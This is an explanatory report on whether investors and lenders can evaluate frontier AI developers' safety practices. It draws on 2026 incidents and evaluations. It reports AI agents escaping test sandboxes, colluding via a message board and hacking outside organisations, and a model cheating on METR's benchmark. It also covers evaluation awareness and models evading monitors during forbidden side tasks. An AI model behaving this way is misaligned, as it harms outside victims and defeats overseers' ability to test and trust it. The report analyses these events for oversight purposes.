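# Whether financiers have the expertise to judge frontier AI safety practices

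## Who finances frontier AI and what safety due diligence would examine

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current best level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic do little else, while Alphabet and Meta also have older and very profitable businesses. The work costs more than the specialist firms earn from customers, so they depend on financiers, which here means anyone who supplies or arranges capital or advises those who do. Some people want financiers to use that position to reward safe developers and refuse careless ones, which could work only if financiers can tell them apart.

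### Who puts up the money, and what each can lose

The money comes as equity (shares that give their holders part ownership of the company) and debt (borrowed money that must be repaid with interest). Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, and its stock market debut and accompanying private placement in November together raised about $119.5 billion before costs, according to Anthropic (2026).

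Totals for AI-related debt depend on what they include. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the $599 billion estimate alongside a Federal Reserve measure of over $680 billion, which excludes one class of private placements. Much of the borrowing comes from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. They had sold over $370.7 billion of bonds by 4 November, roughly a fifth of the year's investment-grade issuance in the United States, according to LSEG data in The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

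A lender often has only an indirect link to the developer whose safety is in question. Inc. Russia (2026) describes a $35 billion deal in which investors led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone paid for specialised Google chips that Anthropic then leased. Anthropic gets the computing without taking on the full amount as debt, and the lenders and lessors keep the risk.

A lender earns a fixed margin but bears the loss if the borrower can't repay. On a hypothetical $100 million loan at two percentage points a year above the lender's own cost of money, the lender makes $2 million in a good year, however well the borrower does. In a bad year it can lose up to $100 million, so a one-in-fifty annual chance of total loss is enough to cancel the margin on average. Lenders therefore care more about a borrower's cash than its promise. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that lenders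 take comfort in a high share valuation but can only be repaid from free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment.

Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but their potential gain is unlimited. Investors in Anthropic's May round bought at a valuation of $965 billion, and the November price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Shareholders profit directly from speed and success, while a delay for safety has an immediate cost and a benefit that may never be visible.

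An underwriter is a bank that buys new shares or bonds from the issuer and resells them to investors for a fee. After the sale, the buyers bear most of the risk, although they can sue over a misleading prospectus (the legal document that describes the offer). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering. Before the offering, the two banks were lobbying credit rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once they listed, according to a Financial Times report that GlobalCapital cites. Analysts and rating agencies put up no money but risk their reputations.

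An asset owner, such as a pension fund, holds small stakes across the economy, usually through fund managers who pick the securities. If one developer profits by pushing costs on to the rest of the economy, the fund gains on one holding and loses on hundreds of others. In principle, that gives it more reason than any other financier to care about harm to outsiders, but it is also the furthest removed from the developer.

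### Due diligence, before and after the money moves

Due diligence is the investigation a financier makes before committing money, and the monitoring that follows. During the investigation, the financier requests documents, questions managers, hires lawyers or engineers, and checks the answers against sources the company does not control, where they exist. The financier then refuses, accepts, or accepts at a higher price or on conditions.

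The second stage lasts as long as the money is invested. A lender checks that the borrower keeps its covenants, promises in the loan contract whose breach gives the lender rights such as demanding early repayment. A venture investor may sit on the board. A public shareholder can vote or sell. The underwriter has almost no second stage, since its commitment ends with the sale.

Safety due diligence applies both stages to a developer's safety practices. The second stage probably matters more when financing a frontier AI developer than when lending against an office block, because the developer replaces its models every few months and has to rework its protections each time.

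### The parts of safety practice

Safety practices are what a developer does to find and limit severe harm from its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and drew out nine recurring elements. For a financier, six parts cover most of the ground:

- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help to cause severe harm. OpenAI gave Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how often the model could turn them into working attacks. From this and other tests OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.
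- Safeguards stop people from putting such a capability to bad use. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Security keeps thieves away from the model and the model away from systems it has no business in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic lists a rule that its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
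- Monitoring watches what models do while they run. OpenAI uses detectors that read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to costlier automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing under watch.
- Incident response is the drill for when something goes wrong. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.
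- Rules on who can halt work settle whose word stops a training run or a release. At OpenAI a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board has formally asked for a delay twice, according to its chair's court testimony, which Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the company's restructuring, quotes.

Developers cover some of these parts more often than others. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve policies described safeguards for released models, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, without which a developer can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

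### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 two AI developers discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) must attack software and retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

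OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the chronology. From 12 May, agents in earlier training runs left one another messages in Artifactory, and an internal team saw some of this in late May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 11 July they used two previously unknown flaws to extract credentials and run commands at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

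Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

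OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of a sealed environment, because a test environment at an outside partner had open internet access by mistake, although the prompt told them they had none. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

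OpenAI and Anthropic both already had monitoring, but it missed where the problems began. OpenAI did not run its monitors of model reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company learned of it only about two months after announcing its $65 billion funding round on 28 May. If an investor had asked in May whether any Claude model had got into an outsider's systems, Anthropic would presumably have said no in good faith. The investor might have found the gap in monitoring by asking which test runs were monitored live.

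### How a safety failure becomes a financial loss

Halted work is the most direct route. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on the models it meant to release, and held back its largest run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, some for longer.

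Experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is the only part of the total cost with a public estimate, and it is small. Even the upper figure is less than 0.2% of the nearly $9 billion that Anthropic, a rival, spent on computing in the first half of 2026. The lost time probably cost more, but outsiders cannot easily value two weeks of lead over a competitor. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company delayed its listing to address safety concerns, so its shareholders also have to wait longer for a public market in their shares.

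Investors paid for preventive safety work in 2026 as well as the costs of the break-ins. In an effort that began in April, before anyone at Anthropic knew of the break-ins, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features.

Lawsuits come more slowly. If a model damages people's systems, they can sue the developer, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them about the danger. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

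Regulation can affect AI developers at different speeds. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking its own published safety framework, so a document that looks voluntary creates legal liability. A government can also act immediately. Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, according to a headline in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. New laws take longer, and members of Congress have responded to the summer's events with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, covered on a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Standard reports that bond investors are concerned about tougher AI rules after the November midterm elections, though they worry mostly about interest rates and returns.

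Lost customers are the route with the least evidence. OpenAI said the July events did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October. It might have grown faster without the disclosure, but a financier who looked only at sales would have seen no penalty.

The danger for a lender is a long halt. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, with more than $70 billion due within twelve months, and a pause in training does not cancel those commitments. A company of that size can absorb a two-week pause, but an order to withdraw its main model for a year could leave it unable to pay.

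### Safe for the world, or safe for the money

Financiers can ask whether a developer is safe for the world or whether their money is safe with it, and the answers may differ. Safety for the world depends on how likely the developer's models are to cause severe harm to anyone. The safety of the money depends on how much of that harm would cause the financier losses, and on all other business risks. A developer with excellent safety practices can still go bankrupt because its computing costs exceed its sales.

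Suppose the developer in the earlier hypothetical $100 million loan has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that also destroys the company. The lender can cover that risk, much as an insurer would, by charging another 0.1 percentage point, or $100,000 a year. The people whom the catastrophe would hurt receive none of that money, and many of them would call the risk intolerable. The loan is therefore sound for the lender even though the developer is dangerous.

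Limited liability widens the gap between the harm a developer could cause and the losses its financiers would bear, because shareholders lose nothing more once a disaster has wiped out the company's value. Fixed loan terms widen it further, because a five-year lender has no stake in what the developer's models do in year six.

As a condition of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests, according to Not For Private Gain, which doubts that the oversight works as intended. A committee with real power to hold back a model therefore counts in OpenAI's favour on safety but, in the short run at least, against it as an investment. A venture fund that wants to sell its shares next year might see the committee as a risk, while a pension fund that expects to own a slice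 of every large company for forty years might see it as a strength.

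## What outsiders cannot see, and what they could not interpret

A pension fund worried about harm to the world and a lender worried about repayment face the same two obstacles when they try to judge a developer's safety practices. The information gap is the difference between what the developer knows about its safety and what an outsider can see. The expertise gap is the difference between what a specialist and a financier can conclude from the same evidence. More disclosure narrows the information gap but does little to narrow the expertise gap, because a bank could receive every test result a developer has and still not know whether the results are good.

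### Lemons and credence goods

The standard economic account of the information gap is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Its main example is used cars, though Akerlof also applied the argument to insurance, employment and credit. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers know only the average quality. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car, which is too little for owners of good cars, so those owners keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market.

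In Akerlof's numerical example, this stops all trade. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*, so every car should change hands. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.

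Akerlof's argument about cars can be applied to stakes in AI developers, with safety in place of quality. A financier who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one offers both the same terms, so the careful one bears the expense of monitoring and delayed releases without getting better terms in return. In Akerlof's market, owners of good cars stop selling them, but a frontier developer can hardly leave the capital market, because it needs the money. It would more likely stay and spend less on the safety that financiers can't see.

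Financiers have still put a great deal of money into frontier AI, probably because most of them are buying growth, which they can see in the revenue, rather than safety. Akerlof's problem arises only for a quality that buyers would pay for if they could observe it, so it would become serious once financiers began offering better terms to safer developers.

Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A company's guarantee against a catastrophe is worth little if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company. A brand name works if buyers eventually find out what they bought, and with safety they may not. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such products, known as credence goods, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can't judge some qualities of a credence good even after the purchase. For example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels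 the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

A frontier developer assesses how dangerous its model is and also decides how much protection the model gets. Surgeons and car mechanics similarly both diagnose a problem and sell the fix, but they earn money from the fix and so gain by exaggerating the problem. A developer has to pay for its safeguards, so it gains by understating the danger.

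For rare disasters, safety is very close to being a credence good. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful developer gets through five years without a catastrophe 99.5% of the time, and the careless one 95.1% of the time. An investor who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after five years without a catastrophe, put the probability that it is careful at 51%.

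Smaller failures, such as jailbreaks and break-ins, show up within months, so a financier can learn from experience with them. But the number of known incidents depends on how hard the developer looks. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. If future models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to evade detection. An investor who favours the developer with the fewest reported incidents may therefore be rewarding the weakest monitoring.

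### What developers withhold

Developers hold some of the missing information and have several reasons to keep it private, not all of them suspicious.

Commercial advantage is one reason companies withhold safety evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model it released in July, has to determine whether AI is dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research, because the company's safety framework treats such a speed-up as a dangerous threshold. Anthropic has internal measures of the speed-up but publishes "limited amounts" of them "for competitive reasons". Rivals could use these measures to learn how much Anthropic gains from its own models, so it treats some of the evidence for its safety conclusion as a trade secret.

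Security is another reason to withhold information, and redaction is the usual method. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to its technical staff, an internal review team and METR, and asked the latter two whether the redactions were appropriate. The public received their assurance but could not read the passages. Reviewers can also be unable to share their evidence. METR's assessment of a later Anthropic model drew on a source that METR said it could not disclose, so readers can't tell how much the assessment relied on it.

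Secrecy can also keep a test valid. Anthropic used two biology tests, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, that contained unpublished genetic sequences. If the sequences had been public, a model might have been trained on them and scored well from memory.

A private investor can sign a confidentiality agreement and see some of this. Buyers of listed shares mostly have to rely on the prospectus and public reports. A stock market listing gives the public more information, but it can make candid private conversations with investors harder. In the United States, for example, a listed company generally can't tell one shareholder important facts it hasn't made public unless that shareholder promises to keep them confidential, and the shareholder then can't trade on them.

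### What developers do after the money arrives

A used car's quality is already set when the buyer pays, but an AI developer's safety depends largely on what its staff do after it receives funding. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party to a contract can change its conduct where the other can't observe it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment that covers all its models, disclosed several examples. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the one in its headline and another in which an access path stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, people could use the path to reach Mythos Preview, a powerful model Anthropic had announced in April, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took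 the model itself. But a financier who asked about response times would have heard about the 90 minutes, although the weak point was the weeks before discovery.

Some conduct that outsiders can't see weakens the evidence financiers later rely on. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi, lists the August report's disclosures, including training that exposed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to pressure from grading. METR had praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to conceal its intentions. After such training, a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence of good intentions, but an outsider who doesn't know about the training has no reason to discount it.

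The developer can also change its own rules. According to thezvi, Anthropic reworded its thresholds, and the one for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. The new wording may be better. Still, a lender whose covenant required compliance with "the developer's safety framework" would have let the borrower change its own obligations.

### What developers do not know either

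A financier with all of a developer's information would still know only as much as the developer. This is a serious limit, because developers often don't understand their own models.

Sometimes the facts are in the records but nobody has found them. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its past test runs. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found among them a fourth break-in from January 2026, three months before the earliest case the company had disclosed.

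In other cases, a test no longer gives a clear answer because models do too well on it. Anthropic used to run a set of automated research tasks that could rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them could not do much research alone. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them. That doesn't prove the model can replace a researcher, so Anthropic now relies mostly on its staff's experience of working with it.

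The most awkward source of ignorance is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Financiers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but if the model can detect a test, the results may show only how it behaves when tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, they gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen piece of real use does, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

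Developers usually count only how often a model remarks on being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 put this at about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Such a count is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In the part of the Opus 5 card that justifies the risk rating, Anthropic gives no rate and calls the levels "elevated", though lower than in some other recent models.

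Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions about Opus 5. Its main precaution was to make the tests realistic by using real Anthropic code and situations drawn from real working sessions. thezvi doubts the similar argument in the August report, because evaluation awareness undermines the tests far more if the model really is dangerous. A model that misbehaves only when unobserved passes because it notices the test, while a well-behaved model would pass anyway. The objection seems right, and it makes the exact rate at which a model recognises tests important. Suppose a dangerous model faces ten tests and misbehaves in any it fails to recognise. If it has an 80% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it passes all ten about 11% of the time. At 98%, it passes all ten about 82% of the time, and "elevated" could describe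 either recognition rate.

METR, an expert outside evaluator, showed the same kind of ignorance when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

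The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

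METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but it meant the outside assessment relied partly on the developer's figures. A financier with complete access to METR's data would have had the same three numbers and been less able to judge which to believe.

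### Four judgements about the same evidence

Judging a safety practice means asking, in order of increasing difficulty, whether a policy exists, whether the developer followed it, whether it works, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anyone who can read a contract can establish that a policy exists. This takes mostly legal skills, such as noticing whether a developer "will" do something or "may" do it. Banks and funds have plenty of people with these skills.

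An auditor can check whether the developer followed the policy by tracing a rule to the records it should have produced, checking a sample and asking whether the records are complete. The missed January break-in was a failure of completeness, a problem auditors routinely look for in warehouses and payrolls. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked how Anthropic compiled its list of runs with internet access. But the auditor would need permission to see the logs and enough technical help to know which systems keep them.

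To judge whether a practice works, a financier needs someone who has done similar work. Anthropic, for example, had to decide whether Opus 5 could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, an earlier and more restricted Anthropic model, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 weaker, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other.

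A statistician might object that the comparison involves only three runs. A biologist might reply that the way Opus 5 failed, by getting stuck checking its own work, is more informative than the number of runs. Anthropic noted that it had not run these experiments at scale. A financier can follow this disagreement without being able to judge who is right.

Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires a forecast and a value judgement. Even specialists with the same papers disagree about the forecast. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR found that the company had based this mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because most of its tests were no longer hard enough for its models. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would likely have disagreed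 with the conclusion.

Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a value judgement that technical training doesn't settle. A lender is the right party to decide how much risk to its own $100 million is tolerable, and probably does this better than an AI researcher would. But neither has special standing to decide what risk is tolerable for the people a catastrophe would hurt.

### How a novice can choose between experts

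A financier who can't answer the harder questions can try to work out whose answers to trust. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice doesn't know enough to test what either of them says.

A novice can't check the technical premises of two experts' arguments but can notice whether only one of them answers the other's objections. Goldman admits that a smooth reply may reflect debating skill rather than expertise.

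Agreement from other experts is useful only if they reached their views somewhat independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

Credentials, such as degrees and professional accreditation, show that other experts have judged a person competent. They are most useful in a field where experts agree on what competence is.

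An expert's interests can be a reason to doubt their claims. Someone who knows nothing about a drug can still see that the doctor praising it owns shares in its maker.

The last kind is the track record. Goldman argues that novices can use it, even though they presumably couldn't judge past claims when they were made, because some claims later become checkable by anyone. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right.

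Some people fall between Goldman's novice and his experts. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, describes interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field fluently without being able to practise it. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers tried to tell from the answers which was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

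Collins and Evans distinguish this expertise from the knowledge that comes only from reading technical papers. A reader who never talks to specialists doesn't know which papers the field has stopped taking seriously. An analyst who reads every system card has the same problem, and would need long contact with the people who run the tests to overcome it. Even then, the analyst could not answer some questions. thezvi, who critiques AI developers' documents for a living, still found several of Anthropic's claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

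### From "very low" to "low"

A credit officer reviewing a loan to a company that leases chips to Anthropic might read in the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against what their makers intend) is "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model with different safeguards, came out in September and rates the risk "low". To the officer, this would look like a downgrade. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gave the same impression in August, when it reported the change as it first appeared.

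The comparison with credit ratings is misleading. Rating agencies publish how often borrowers in each grade have defaulted, so a downgrade translates roughly into a higher probability of loss. Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" in the passages that justify them. It says it moved to "low" in the August risk report because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The new model played no part in the move. The word can also change by accident, as it did in the summary of an earlier card, which rated alignment risk "low" where the main text had "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June.

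The officer can check in a few minutes that a policy exists. Anthropic's framework commits the company to assess its models for catastrophic risks and publish the findings, and Anthropic did both.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed its policy. The Opus 5 card came out a day after Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and six days before it publicly reported the three break-ins. The card's section on alignment risk doesn't mention the break-ins, though its authors may have finished it before they knew about them. An officer with an auditor's habits would ask when the company last updated the rating's evidence and who could have delayed the card.

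The officer is likely to get lost when judging whether the oversight works. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model completes a forbidden side task without a second model, the monitor, detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it could not reason beforehand and in 13.9% when it could. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% either way. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor, which makes its success more impressive and the apparent deterioration from 15% to 22% harder to interpret. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its launch, and the officer has no independent way to judge that conclusion.

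Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the loan. The August report covers the misalignment risk of existing models, but a five-year loan is exposed to models that nobody has trained yet, and neither "low" nor "very low" applies to those.

Goldman's five kinds of evidence help a little more. Anthropic published its argument as a chain of claims, so the officer can see whether it answers objections. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The officer can ask the company why such a passage didn't change the conclusions, without needing to know the answer.

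Among other experts, thezvi supports the rating of "low" but rejects some of the claims beneath it, including the claim that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. He would have wanted "low" even if he had accepted nearly all of Anthropic's arguments, because so much about the models is uncertain. The September card also cites METR, which assessed the model's ability to automate AI research and did not rate misalignment, though readers could easily mistake the citation for a second endorsement. METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own, so its view is only partly independent.

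Credentials don't distinguish insiders from outsiders, because AI safety evaluation has no long-established licence like an accountant's. The employees who rated Anthropic's models are among the people best qualified to do so.

The officer can learn more from Anthropic's interests. The company was a few months from selling shares to the public and had good reason to prefer the calmer wording, "very low". It chose the more worrying wording even though it believed its arguments supported "very low", and a statement against one's own interest deserves some extra trust. That trust should be limited, because the break-ins were already public and "very low" would have been harder to defend. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk report, but according to thezvi it had not done so.

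The track record is the most useful evidence, because events over the summer let anyone check some of the technical claims. In April Anthropic had reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and had written that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. By August, outsiders knew that its monitoring had missed real break-ins for months. Those misses are evidence about the monitors, and Anthropic's low estimate of the risk depends partly on the monitors being good enough to catch a misbehaving model. The Next Web overlooks this when it treats the move to "low" as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. For the credit officer, the monitoring failure matters more than the change of adjective. Before lending, the bank can ask how Anthropic knows that its list of monitored test runs is complete.

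## What investors, lenders and analysts ask now

Financiers seem to ask few questions like the credit officer's about whether a list of test runs is complete. The evidence is patchy because investors and lenders usually sign confidentiality agreements before they see anything useful. It comes mainly from published checklists, analysts' notes, and what bankers and investors tell reporters, and most of it concerns growth, margins, competitors and the cost of computing.

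### A checklist for venture investors

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, from the University of Tennessee, lists 81 questions for investors to ask AI start-ups. The investor asks three of them in a 15-minute call before the full investigation: whether the company will give a live demonstration with inputs the investor supplies, what its gross margin is (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service), and what its three biggest customers use the product for every day. The other 78 begin with whether the AI is real, since some start-ups have secretly used people to do work they credited to software.

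The table below sorts the questions by the six parts of safety practice. A question with several sub-points counts once. The counts are on the high side because they include every question about ordinary computer security.

| Part of safety practice | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 0 | |
| Safeguards | 6 | Can crafted inputs make the model produce dangerous output? |
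| Security | 14 | Where does the company store its model weights, and who has access? |
| Monitoring | 1 | Does it keep logs of outputs, errors and corrections? |
| Incident response | 4 | How quickly does it detect and respond to a failure? |
| Rules on who can halt work | 0 | |

Of the 81 questions, 25 bear on safety practice, but most of those are about protecting the start-up's customers and property. For example, one covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they are valuable and easy to steal. None is about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which is reasonable for a company that sells, say, bookkeeping software built on another firm's model. Frontier developers come up mainly as suppliers whose security failures could spread to the start-up.

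An investor who used this checklist on a frontier developer would miss a lot. One question is whether the company has had any security incidents, and in May 2026 Anthropic could still have truthfully answered no. The checklist's red flags wouldn't have helped much either. One is a gross margin below 50% at scale. That would have flagged Anthropic, whose margin the research firm PitchBook put at about 44% in the second quarter, but it wouldn't have revealed the hole in the company's monitoring.

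Funds that put billions of dollars into one developer probably ask more than this, but they don't publish their questions.

### What analysts score

Analysts do publish some of their reasoning. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note from June, gave the company 8.2 out of 10 for business quality. The figure is a weighted average of five scores:

| Dimension | Weight | Score | What it mainly covers |
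|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Business customers, contract sizes and repeat spending |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Revenue for each dollar raised |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | Corporate form, voting control and flexibility after listing |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | How hard customers would find it to switch to a rival |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Cost and reliability of the computing supply |

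None of these scores is based on safety practices. Governance comes closest, because it covers the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could affect whether anyone can stop a dangerous release. Rolfes treats the trust's status as an unknown that could slow the regulator's review of the listing or change shareholders' rights. The governance score has little effect on the total. If it fell to 5.5, the bottom of Rolfes's range, Anthropic's overall score would drop from 8.2 to 7.7, still far above OpenAI's 4.8.

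Safe Superintelligence (SSI) scored 2.3, the lowest of the five companies. It was founded to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before selling any other product, and it had no revenue.

Rolfes set out to measure business quality, and the note came out before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins. Still, a safety failure could lower several of the five scores, for example if customers left or a supplier cut off computing power, and the note doesn't examine any of these effects. The tail risks Rolfes thought the market had not priced in were a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad outcome for SpaceX's listing.

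### What lenders could not get

In early June 2026, the week Anthropic filed its listing documents confidentially, Semafor reported that the company had resisted sharing financial information with prospective lenders. The lenders were considering $4.6 billion of notes that depended on Anthropic alone, without a backstop from the chip company Broadcom. Some said they had not seen Anthropic's finances in detail, and some turned the deal down for that reason. Semafor noted that such disclosures are standard in lending.

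Anthropic evidently thought it could withhold information that borrowers normally provide. Lenders don't customarily require evidence about safety monitoring, so a lender that asked for it would probably have received even less. But some lenders did decline to take part because information was missing. If lenders came to require safety records as standard, a developer that refused to share them might lose lenders in the same way.

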